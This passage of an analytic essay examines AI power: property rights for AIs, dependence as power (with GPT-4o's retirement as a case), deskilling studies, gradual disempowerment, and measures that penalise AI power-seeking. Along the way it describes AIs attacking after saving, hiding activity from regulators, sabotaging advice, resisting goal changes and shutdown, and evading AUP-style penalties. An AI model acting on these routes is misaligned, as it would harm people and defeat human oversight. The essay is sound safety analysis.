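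### What an AI might do with the money

The obvious objection is that an AI could use its property to become dangerous, by buying computing power to improve itself, or weapons and political influence. Salib and Goldstein answer this by sorting AIs according to how powerful they are when they get the rights. An AI so weak that people could always control it wouldn't become a threat by owning things, and one strong enough to defeat us without losses would do so with or without rights. The rights make a difference only to AIs in between. In the model, such an AI attacks if it has no rights, so at worst the rights delay a conflict that would have happened anyway.

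They concede that the delay could be disastrous, because an AI might trade peacefully for years, save, and attack once it no longer feared the consequences or needed the trade. To prevent this, they would attach duties to the rights. For example, an AI might have to keep records of how it used its computing power, and the law could forbid it to invest in weapons or to improve itself without human oversight. They also want people to invest in defences. Even an off-switch that worked only some of the time would make an attack riskier, and so would a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency.

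They expect trade to remain worthwhile for longer than most people think. Even an AI that did everything better than we do would have limited time and computing power. It might prefer to spend them on its best work and pay people to maintain the servers. But it would have less reason to keep people alive if, say, it was short of energy that people also needed.

This answer is strong for an AI that would otherwise attack, but much weaker for one that would otherwise just do its job. Claudius, for example, had no rights and didn't try to overthrow anyone. Salib and Goldstein reply that they are concerned with far more capable systems, and cite experiments in which existing models resisted attempts to change their goals. Giving AIs savings may be worth the risk if most capable AIs turn out to be dangerous without rights. But if developers can build AIs that work well and want little for themselves,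 the savings only add a danger. We don't yet know which kind of AI we will have.

People might also have to give up more to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both should prefer a peaceful split that gives them more than that. If the AI's savings then raised its chance of winning to 90 per cent, it could expect 72 per cent from a war, and people would have to accept less than 28 per cent to avoid one. Both sides would still prefer trade to war, but people would have lost a good deal without any fighting.

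The duties raise the problem of hidden cost again. A regulator can require an AI to log its computing, but someone has to check whether the hours it recorded as vaccine research were spent on vaccines. Salib and Goldstein suggest penalties much larger than the immediate harm, since an AI that secretly bought influence might not have harmed anyone yet. Large penalties help when a regulator catches few offenders, but they don't help it catch an AI that hides its activities too well for people to find them.

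Another worry is that an AI with rights could go to court to stop people from switching it off. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) answers that courts already balance one person's rights against another's, and that an AI may be less willing to cooperate with people who can delete it at will. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) adds that taking an AI offline for a while needn't do it lasting harm, so a temporary shutdown might not conflict with its rights. That is a reasonable answer for temporary shutdowns, but it helps less if the AI has to stay off permanently, or if it owns the computers it runs on, as *Against Coercion* proposes.

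Developers may object for a simpler reason. AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025) discusses whether companies could profit from AIs with rights. A company that can't keep what its AI earns has less reason to spend billions on training it. The company might recover the money as Becker's employers did, by paying the AI less until the training costs were covered. But a rival in a state that bars AIs from owning property could keep everything its AI earned and charge the dairy less for the same repair.

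People could also reward an AI without adding to its savings. If an AI wanted more wetlands, the dairy could put £50 towards restoring a marsh each time the AI fixed a pump. The AI would then have a reason to do the job well without gaining any power. But it would have to believe that the dairy would pay, and an AI that forgets everything when the session closes can't check next month. A human trustee could hold the money for it, and the rule in *Keech v Sandford* would forbid the trustee to profit from it. However, English courts generally enforce a trust for a purpose only if the purpose is charitable, so this would work better for an AI that wanted wetlands than for one that wanted paperclips.

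## Whether other people's reliance is a gain that remains

An AI that earns nothing, forgets every job and works without a name can still become hard to do without. Suppose the dairy has used an AI for all its pump repairs for five years. The maintenance staff have retired or moved on, and nobody left at the plant could find a resonance. The AI has kept none of the gains the engineer did, but the dairy can't make yoghurt for long without its help. If that gives the AI power over the dairy, then leaving it without money, memory or a name has not kept it weak. The dairy is in a similar position to Hegel's master, who came to depend on the man who worked for him.

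### Power as the other side's dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson thought it meaningless to call someone powerful without saying over whom. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, treated power as a property of the relation between two parties and put it in one line:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

The left side is A's power over B, meaning how much of B's resistance A could overcome. The right side is B's dependence on A, which rises with how much B wants the things A controls and falls with how easily B can get them elsewhere, allowing for what B would have to give up to do so. Emerson gave only the direction of these effects and left the exact formula to experiment, so the numbers below are illustrative.

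Suppose a month of pump maintenance is worth £9,000 to the dairy, and a repair company charges £2,000 for it. If nobody else can do the work, the contract leaves the dairy £7,000 a month better off. The company could raise its price, or insist on seeing the dairy's sales records, and the dairy would put up with this until the demands cost it £7,000 a month. Now suppose two more companies offer the same service at the same price, and switching costs £500. The dairy will leave if it expects the first company's demands to cost more than £500 in all. The dairy needs its pumps as much as before, and the company is as good at fixing them, but the company has lost most of its power over the dairy.

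Dependence can run both ways. If the dairy is the company's only customer, the company has to be careful too. Emerson thought that two people who badly need each other can each have a great deal of influence, so equal dependence doesn't cancel out. He listed four changes that can restore the balance when dependence is unequal. The weaker party can want the thing less, find another source, or give the stronger party something to value in the relationship, such as status. Weaker parties can also join together, so that the stronger one can't turn from one to another.

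Power of this kind is narrower than money because it works only on people who need what A supplies, but it can influence those people in matters far removed from that need. Emerson pointed out that someone who depends on another person for love and respect might let that person draw him into crime. A dairy that depends on a company for repairs might likewise give up things that have nothing to do with pumps. The company doesn't need a good reputation, since a customer with no alternative may keep buying from a supplier it distrusts.

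But useful work doesn't always make people dependent. The engineer moved two brackets, and if they hold for twenty years, the dairy will need her less than before. A good driving instructor also makes herself unnecessary. So a producer can create a lot of value without gaining this kind of power. She gains it when customers have to keep coming back and can't easily go to someone else.

### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

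One AI model seems to have gained some protection because people wanted it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked it to. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), the model came back for paying subscribers, and some users had become attached to its people-pleasing style.

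OpenAI (2026) later gave two reasons for bringing GPT-4o back. Some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. The first is an ordinary switching cost, like the dairy's £500. The second is closer to having no alternative, because a user who wants that personality can't get it from a model that is only better at the work.

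None of these accounts suggests that GPT-4o asked anyone to save it. But its users depended on it, and OpenAI depended to some extent on those users, who could cancel their subscriptions. That was enough to keep the model in ChatGPT for about six more months, although it had no money or legal rights. OpenAI also says that the feedback directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. If GPT-4o had wanted later models to share some of its manner, its users' complaints would have helped.

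The protection lasted only until 13 February 2026, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. That figure may understate how many people cared, because OpenAI had restored the model for paying subscribers and didn't say whether the percentage was of subscribers or of all users. OpenAI had also given users an alternative by letting them choose a "Friendly" style for the newer models and adjust how warm and enthusiastic those models were. This time GPT-4o stayed out of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* still listed it as retired after GPT-5.1 was retired too in March, although programmers could go on using both through the API.

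GPT-4o's position therefore depended on how much its users wanted it and how much OpenAI minded losing them. OpenAI could reduce users' demand for it by offering a substitute, and had fewer users to lose as people moved to newer models. A system trying to stay in use might have made itself harder to retire, for example by encouraging people to confide in it or telling them that its successor would be cold. A developer could accidentally produce much the same attachment by rewarding a model for keeping people talking.

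### Skills that people lose or never learn

Doing a job yourself is also an alternative to using a supplier. If people lose that ability because an AI does the work, they become more dependent on it even though it has gained no new skill.

Some Polish doctors may have become worse at finding growths in the bowel after an AI started helping them. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced AI detectors at the end of 2021 as part of a trial in which the detector ran on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) could therefore compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the detector arrived and the three months after.

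Before they had the detector, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, on days without it, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

It's hard to be sure that the detector caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, and busier doctors may have missed more. The rate fell furthest at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, as we would expect if those starting rates had been unusually high by chance. The average number of advanced adenomas,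 the more worrying kind, hardly changed. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for the patients' age and sex, but they called for randomised trials. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

Even if the detector was responsible, three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspected that the doctors had become less motivated and less focused when working without it. That change might disappear within weeks if the detector were taken away. While it lasts, though, the clinics may need the detector just to do about as well as they did before they had it. With the detector running, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, which was not significantly different from their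 original unaided rate.

Other people may never learn the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library that helps a program do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half of them, chosen at random, had access to an AI assistant based on GPT-4o that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

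The programmers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points. (The paper reports this as 17 per cent, and Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, gives the averages as 50 per cent with AI and 67 per cent without.) The programmers with AI weren't significantly faster on average, though all of them finished, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors. The group without AI had made more errors during the tasks and had to work out how to fix them on their own.

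How much participants learned also varied with how they used the assistant. Four who left all the coding to the AI finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39 per cent. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it about the result scored 86 per cent. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the curious ones might have learned more with any tool.

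InfoQ (2026) quotes the objection that the experiment measures how people learn a new library, not how AI affects programmers in general. That is a fair limit, and the quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what people remembered later. But people have to learn new things at work all the time, and the dairy's next pump might be one of them. In an early pilot, 35 per cent of the people whom Shen and Tamkin had told to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, after a more explicit warning, about a quarter still did.

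*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment on whether people understood their own work. Fifty-four computing students built a web game similar to noughts and crosses, some with an agent that edited their code directly and others with a chatbot that gave only short, general examples. The students with the agent built a more accurate game but did much worse on questions about how their own code worked. Everyone then had to add features without the agent. The students who had used it did slightly better overall, but worse after allowing for the better game they started from. They still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy to use.

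Programmers' accounts are mixed. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), they reported reading less documentation and learning fewer new languages when they worked with AI, but solving hard problems on their own about as often. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2 per cent of respondents named loss of skill as a challenge, although 19 of the 20 people interviewed said they built up their understanding before handing unfamiliar work to AI. One programmer who had used AI to build a project with tools he didn't know could check that it worked, but not whether the code was any good.

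That programmer needs AI to maintain his project, but not necessarily the same AI, because a rival company's agent can read the same files. The students could also have taken their games to another agent. Losing skill therefore makes people more dependent on AI in general, but it gives a particular AI much power over them only if switching is difficult.

### When states and employers need people less

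Whole societies could become dependent in a similar way. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. People can vote, strike and boycott companies. They also supply labour, taxes and soldiers, so even a government that cares little for its citizens has some reason to educate them and keep them content. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending, funded largely by wages, makes up about 70 per cent of the economy.

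If AI can do nearly all this work more cheaply, workers will no longer receive most of the money. A state funded by taxes on AI companies will have less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues don't assume that any AI seeks power. A firm that insists on human decisions loses business to one that doesn't, and people stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes it harder to do without AI later. Citizens might try to protect their wages through politics, but the companies that profit from replacing them can spend those profits on political influence. In the worst case, people can't influence anything important or afford land and energy.

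One of Emerson's examples shows how this could happen without the AI doing anything to anyone. Two children are each other's only playmates until a third moves into the neighbourhood and makes friends with one of them. That child now needs his first friend less and slowly comes to dominate him, though the newcomer hasn't met the other child. If AI is the newcomer, the added power over workers goes to the employer who can use it, not to the AI.

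Kulveit and colleagues think that a good deal of power could also pass to AI systems, because AI would do too much work too quickly for people to supervise. That seems possible, but it needs a separate argument. Their main argument shows how people could lose power, but that power could go to the owners of AI rather than to the AI systems.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička doubts that people would let disempowerment go so far. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues count the feedback that makes it worse but leave out the feedback that could slow it down. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. Their expectations also matter. A bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, the belief that AI is about to displace people could cause a major conflict long before it does. Jedlička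 compares a new technology to an open door, an image he takes from the historian Alex Roland, because people still decide whether to walk through it.

Kulveit and colleagues did consider whether people would notice and resist. They answered that pressures in the economy, culture and politics reinforce one another, which makes resistance hard. Jedlička is right that this doesn't show that resistance would fail. Workers have overcome a similar disadvantage by forming unions, which Emerson gave as an example of weaker parties joining together. But a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, so people who wait until AI can replace them will have much less to bargain with. Some people may also not want to resist. The people who organised over GPT-4o were trying to keep an AI running, and Jedlička's list of social forces that could change the course of AI includes attachment as well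 as opposition.

### Withholding the work or changing it

In Emerson's theory, power shows only when one side makes a demand that the other would rather refuse. The dairy depends on its pump even more than on whoever repairs it, but the pump has no power over the dairy because it can't make demands. Likewise, the dairy's reliance on an AI gives the AI power only if the AI can withhold its work or change it for its own purposes. Otherwise the power belongs to the company that runs the AI and can raise the price.

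An AI can sometimes withhold its work by refusing a request. One refusal is unlikely to affect the dairy much, since the company can switch models. But copies of a model share the same weights and may all refuse for the same reason, so ten thousand sessions could stop work on the same morning without communicating, while human workers would have to organise a strike.

Changing the work is harder to detect. An AI with a goal its developer didn't intend could recommend replacing working pumps with a kind that needs constant attention, or write control software that only an AI can understand. The dairy would keep paying because nothing would seem wrong. The AI could do this without remembering earlier jobs, because it could learn from the maintenance records during a single session that nobody at the plant checks its advice.

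Reliance can therefore outlast the job even if the AI has no memory, name or money. But customers usually rely on the service they contracted for more than on the particular AI. If the company replaces the model tonight, the dairy will depend just as much on the new one tomorrow. The old model will keep none of that reliance unless people want that model in particular, as GPT-4o's users did.

Having several suppliers protects the dairy well against a refusal, because it can switch for £500. It protects less well against bad advice, because the dairy has to compare answers from more than one supplier to detect it. Both protections are weaker if all three repair companies rent the same AI model. No single company would have much power over the dairy, but a refusal or a fault in the model could affect all three at once.

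A mechanic who can still find a resonance protects the dairy in both cases, because she can repair the pump if the AI won't and notice when its advice is wrong. She doesn't have to be as fast or as good as the AI to notice bad advice, so she may be worth keeping after it has become cheaper to let the AI do every repair. But she needs practice on real pumps. If she did ten of the year's hundred repairs and each cost £300 more than the AI would have charged, her practice would cost £3,000 a year on top of whatever else the dairy paid to keep her. The dairy might never need her, and a rival that saved the money could sell its yoghurt for slightly less.

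## How a penalty on power would count these gains

A designer who wants to penalise an AI for gaining power has to measure what it learned about pumps, its fee and its reputation on a single scale. Turner's attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures each by how much it would help the AI with other goals. The dairy's reliance on the AI would also count, but only as far as the AI could use it to pursue those goals.

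### The rule

When readers asked Turner about the solar cell, he explained that the AI computes something like

value of a plan = task score − c × power gain

where c is a constant that sets how many points of task score the AI should give up to avoid one unit of power. Turner imagined designers starting with a harsh penalty and easing it until the AI produced reasonable plans. He thought they should reach such plans before they reached power-seeking ones, though he admitted that his idealised version skipped this detail.

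The harder part is measuring the power gain. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, an early post of Turner's, treats power as the set of worlds an agent could reach. Nobody can count those, so his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, uses a sample of other goals instead. For each goal, the AI compares how well it could do after an action with how well it could do after doing nothing for one step, and then averages the differences:

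power change = average of |Q(action) − Q(nothing)|

Here Q is the total reward the AI could expect from then on if it pursued that goal, with later rewards counting for less.

Suppose the AI is about to read the materials science textbook, and its test goals are designing a battery, running a restaurant, fixing a pump and choosing paint for a bridge. If it does nothing, it could score 4, 6, 5 and 5 on them. If it reads the book, it could score 7, 6, 7 and 6. The changes are 3, 0, 2 and 1, which average 1.5. The thesis divides the total change, 6, by the AI's total ability after doing nothing, 20, to get 0.3. This makes the result independent of the choice of units.

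The vertical bars mean that the penalty counts losses as well as gains, which is why the agent in Turner's experiment avoided shoving the box into a corner. If the penalty counted only losses, an AI could avoid being switched off without any penalty, because it can do more when it is on. Only the increases matter for measuring what a producer gets out of a job, and Turner later proposed a version that counts only those.

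### What it costs to avoid a gain

These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured these gains in common units. One AI scores 10 on the task and keeps its knowledge (+3), its fee (+4) and its reputation (+2). Another scores 8, has its memory wiped after the job, and receives no fee or credit.

| | Keeps all three gains | Wiped, unpaid and unnamed |
|---|---|---|
| Task score | 10 | 8 |
| Power kept | 9 | 0 |
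| Value at c = 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Value at c = 0.1 | 9.1 | 8 |

The second AI ranks higher at c = 1 and the first at c = 0.1. They tie when 10 − 9c = 8, at c = 2/9, or about 0.22. By going without the gains, the second AI gives up 2 points of work and avoids 9 units of power, which is two ninths of a point per unit. If it also scored 10 for work, it would rank higher under any penalty, however small. If it scored only 5, c would have to exceed 5/9 for it to rank higher.

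A designer can often do better by treating the gains separately. Suppose forgetting causes 1.5 of the 2 lost points, the missing name causes 0.5 and the missing fee causes none. This split is at least plausible, since forgetting measurably lowered agents' scores in the memory experiments, while agents worked without wages. For each unit of power avoided, the AI then loses no points by giving up the fee, 0.25 by giving up the name and 0.5 by giving up the knowledge. At c = 0.3, the best arrangement is an AI that remembers its work but goes unpaid and unnamed. It scores 9.5 and keeps 3 units of power, for a value of 8.6, compared with 8 for the AI that keeps nothing and 7.3 for the one that keeps everything.

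As with the solar cell, comparing plans can't exclude knowledge that every plan requires. But a harsh penalty can still make the AI refuse the job. A plan that scores 8 and brings 3 unavoidable units is worse than doing nothing once c exceeds 8/3.

### During the job or after it

The figures for the wiped AI leave out the knowledge it held for most of the job. After reading the textbook, it knew materials science as well as the other AI did until the session closed. If the designer counts the most power an AI holds at any time, the wiped AI has gained 3 units, and its value is 8 − 3c. The designer's preference now changes at c = 1/3 instead of 2/9. At c = 0.3, the designer would choose the wiped AI, by 8 to 7.3, when counting power at the end, but the other AI, by 7.3 to 7.1, when counting the peak.

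The better count depends on whether the designer fears what an AI might do during a job or what it could build up over many jobs. Only the count at the end measures the gains an AI keeps, but it would allow the AI to hold enormous power during the job, as long as it gave everything back by the end.

A designer can also measure a gain in power too early. In one of the thesis's gridworlds, the agent will be switched off unless it disables an off-switch within two steps. If the only test goal is to stay on, disabling the switch at the first step incurs a penalty of just 1, because an agent that waits can still disable it at the second step. At the discount rate Turner used, the penalty would be 250 if the comparison were with an agent that does get switched off. His simpler agent made the one-step comparison and disabled the switch, except when the penalty was so harsh that the agent wouldn't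 finish any task. An agent that looked nine steps ahead, and compared acting once with doing nothing throughout, left the switch alone.

The same error could make the penalty miss a gain that the AI keeps. An AI working on the dairy's pump might copy its notes to a file that will survive the session. It could also copy them a minute later, so copying them now barely changes what it can do. The one-step comparison would assign almost no penalty to the copy, even though the AI would keep nothing if the session ended without one.

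Comparing the final result with a world in which the AI never acted causes a different problem, because it can give the AI a reason to undo its own work. The thesis describes a robot that earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts the vase back on the belt so that the world looks as it would have without the robot. An AI that fixed the dairy's pump might likewise loosen the brackets afterward, if a working pump would help it with its other goals.

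Turner avoided this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step. But under that comparison, forgetting the textbook does not cancel the penalty the AI received for reading it. The thesis's version also penalizes losses of power, so deliberately erasing the knowledge would add a second penalty. A designer who wants the AI to keep nothing from each job would do better to have the company wipe the AI than to expect AUP to make it wipe itself.

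### Power the AI already had

Wiping an AI returns it to its starting point, where it may already be powerful. Suppose one model begins with 2 units of materials science and reaches 5 by reading the book, while another learned the same material in training and begins at 5. At c = 1, the first loses 3 points and the second loses none, although both finish with the same knowledge. A developer who used the penalty to choose between them would favour the one that started with more power.

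Current language models learn much of what they know in training. An AI asked to invent a solar cell probably knows a good deal of materials science before it starts, and a penalty that applies only during the task would leave out almost all of that knowledge.

A limit on the power an AI holds would cover some of what AUP misses. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) recommends the principle of least privilege, a safety engineering rule that gives an agent only the permissions and power it needs for its task. If the dairy's AI came with a password to the payroll, AUP wouldn't penalize the AI for keeping it, but least privilege would require the dairy to revoke it. The principle is harder to apply to skill, because a developer can easily revoke a password but can't easily remove knowledge of chemistry from a model's weights. The dairy could instead use a smaller model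 limited to pumps, if one existed and worked as well.

It also helps less with broad tasks. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that developers have strong incentives to build agents that can accomplish many different goals, and that such agents have reason to acquire power. Running the dairy takes considerable power even at a minimum, far more than fixing a pump.

Turner noticed a related problem in his formula. It divides a gain by the AI's existing ability, so the same gain counts for less as the AI becomes more powerful. An increase of 6 is 30 per cent for an AI whose abilities total 20, but only 3 per cent for one whose abilities total 200. He also suspected that small increases near the best possible result can be the dangerous ones. An AI might get from 50 to 90 per cent of that result by being more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions, but getting from 90 to 99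 per cent would probably involve taking power away from people. He proposed dividing instead by how much the AI would lose by doing nothing, which keeps the penalty from shrinking as the AI becomes more powerful.

### How a capable AI might get around the measure

In 2020 Turner described how a very capable AI could become powerful without raising its measured power. The measure covers only the test goals, so the AI could look for ways to get much better at its real goal while its ability at the test goals stayed the same. For example, it might build a machine that would hold it back whenever it pursued a test goal. Its measured power would then stay low however much power it actually had.

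Turner's remedy was to make the AI's own task the test goal, so that it loses points for becoming better able to do that task. It then can't hide an improvement without giving the improvement up. But the researcher Stuart Armstrong found that the AI could get around this version too, by building a helper that restrains it for a while and then pursues the same task on its behalf. The AI itself would look no more capable than before. Armstrong thought the basic problem was that an AI able to restrict its own future actions can change its own score on the measure, and Turner largely agreed.

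Turner compared the remedy to telling a factory manager to make a lot of paperclips this month without increasing production capacity or upgrading the machines. Another researcher asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, or switch to a different steel that caused fewer defects. Turner thought these were good questions but didn't settle them. Learning by doing makes them harder, because a factory that improves with output could hardly make the month's paperclips without becoming better able to make them.

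Another objection was that an AI can cause a disaster without gaining power. Suppose an AI's task is to design viruses in a laboratory. The revised penalty would apply if the AI read biology textbooks, because they make it better at its task, but not if it let a virus escape and start a pandemic that didn't help it design more viruses. Counting a producer's gains is therefore a poor substitute for checking how its work affects other people.

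Turner soon doubted that such penalties could be relied on. He thought there was a decent chance that no simple version would be airtight, and that limiting one AI might not help if many systems together caused people to lose control gradually. By then he valued the research more for helping people think clearly about power than as a way to restrain advanced AI. In his thesis two years later, he stated plainly that the work didn't offer a reliable way to prevent AI agents from seeking power.

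He later raised a more basic doubt, adding a warning to the 2020 posts that they treat a reward as if it specified the AI's goal, which he had come to regard as a serious misconception. Rewards in training change how an AI tends to behave, but the AI doesn't necessarily adopt them as its goal. If he is right, a developer could subtract c × power gain from every reward and still produce an AI with no aversion to gaining power. The worked example would describe what the training rewarded, and the developer would still have to test what the AI had learned.

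### When power can be ranked

The example also assumed that each gain has a definite size. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asked when we can say that one position gives an agent more power than another if we know nothing about what the agent wants.

Tarsney compared positions by the probabilities of different outcomes that an agent could bring about from each. One position clearly gives more power than another if the agent could do everything from it that it could from the other, and more. He proved that an agent with unknown goals is more likely than not to choose such a position. Free information never makes an agent less powerful in this sense, because the agent can ignore what it learned and act as before. Money and computing power can improve an agent's chances of reaching its goal, whatever that is, although Tarsney cautioned that this idealises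 them considerably. So the knowledge and the fee in the example both count as power. It is less clear whether the name does, because a producer with a record may find it harder to pass as a stranger.

He conceded that real choices are rarely this simple, since most close off some possibilities while opening others. He then proved that no complete ranking of positions can predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. The proof holds for three or more outcomes and can be illustrated with four. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise any one outcome's chance to a half, leaving the others at a sixth each.

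An agent that wants to avoid one outcome and is happy with any other should choose the first position, where it is certain to be satisfied, over the second, where its chance is 5/6. An agent that is happy with only one outcome should choose the second, where its chance is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Tarsney also considered measuring power by the agent's best chance of bringing about each possible event, averaged over all events. That average is the same for both positions, though neither agent would be indifferent between them.

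This is less of a problem for a penalty than for a prediction, because a designer can penalize the AI for gaining abilities without knowing what it would choose. But the +3, +4 and +2 depend on which test goals the designer picked. The textbook would have counted as a larger gain if all four goals had involved materials, and might have counted as none if all four had involved restaurants. Averaging can also result in a small penalty for the kind of power that suits the AI's real goal, and Turner's machine would exploit that gap.

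The ranking problem fades at the extreme. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would have at least as much power as any other on every reasonable measure, and nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore thought that arguments about power-seeking apply more strongly to AIs with a good chance of gaining such power than to AIs with many rivals, for which seeking power is risky and means giving up other things. The gains from a job usually fall far short of that extreme, so there may be no answer to whether a contact is worth more than a fee until we know what the producer wants.

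### Giving the AI the job of protecting people's power

Turner measured the AI's abilities largely because people's are harder to specify. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, attempted the harder measurement, and made people's long-term power the AI's whole objective. The AI doesn't try to find out what anyone actually wants. It considers many things a person might want and estimates her chance of achieving each one, allowing for what she knows, how well she reasons and how others behave. With the authors' preferred setting, her power is

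log₂(p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

where each p is her chance of achieving one of the possible goals. If the dairy's manager could achieve any of four goals for certain, she would have log₂ 4, or 2 bits of power. If she had only an even chance of achieving whichever of the four she chose, she would have log₂ 1, or none. Squaring the chances gives the AI a reason to make people's options reliable as well as numerous.

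The AI then combines everyone's power, giving most weight to people who have little. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives much of the formula from stated principles, including one that favours moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one. In the simplest case, the total is 2 for two people with 3 bits each, but about 0.9 if one has 1 bit and the other has 5. The AI is more likely to choose actions that score higher, but it doesn't always choose the highest-scoring one, because pushing any measure to its limit is risky.

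Such an AI would face no penalty for having the knowledge, fee and reputation in the worked example, which would matter only through their effects on people. It would have a reason to remember the dairy's pumps if that made its repairs more reliable, and to hand over the fee if the money did more for people in their own hands. According to both papers, an AI with this objective would accept correction but also protect itself from harm and disempowerment. A developer who wanted the AI to come away from each job with nothing might therefore find that it had reasons to keep what it gained.

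Whether to trust an AI that has this objective with those gains depends on how well it understands people, because it could keep power that it wrongly believed was good for everyone. AUP doesn't depend on that understanding, since it considers only the AI's own abilities. Heitzig and Potham offered only a "cautious assessment" that their objective might be safer than giving an AI more direct goals. The 2026 paper leaves tests of the approach and practical ways to estimate people's power to a companion paper, while AUP has at least passed some tests in small artificial worlds.

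The objective also doesn't account for people's reliance on the AI, because it measures what they could achieve given how the AI is going to behave. If the AI predicts that it will keep fixing the dairy's pumps, the manager can count as powerful even though nobody at the plant could fix a pump without the AI.
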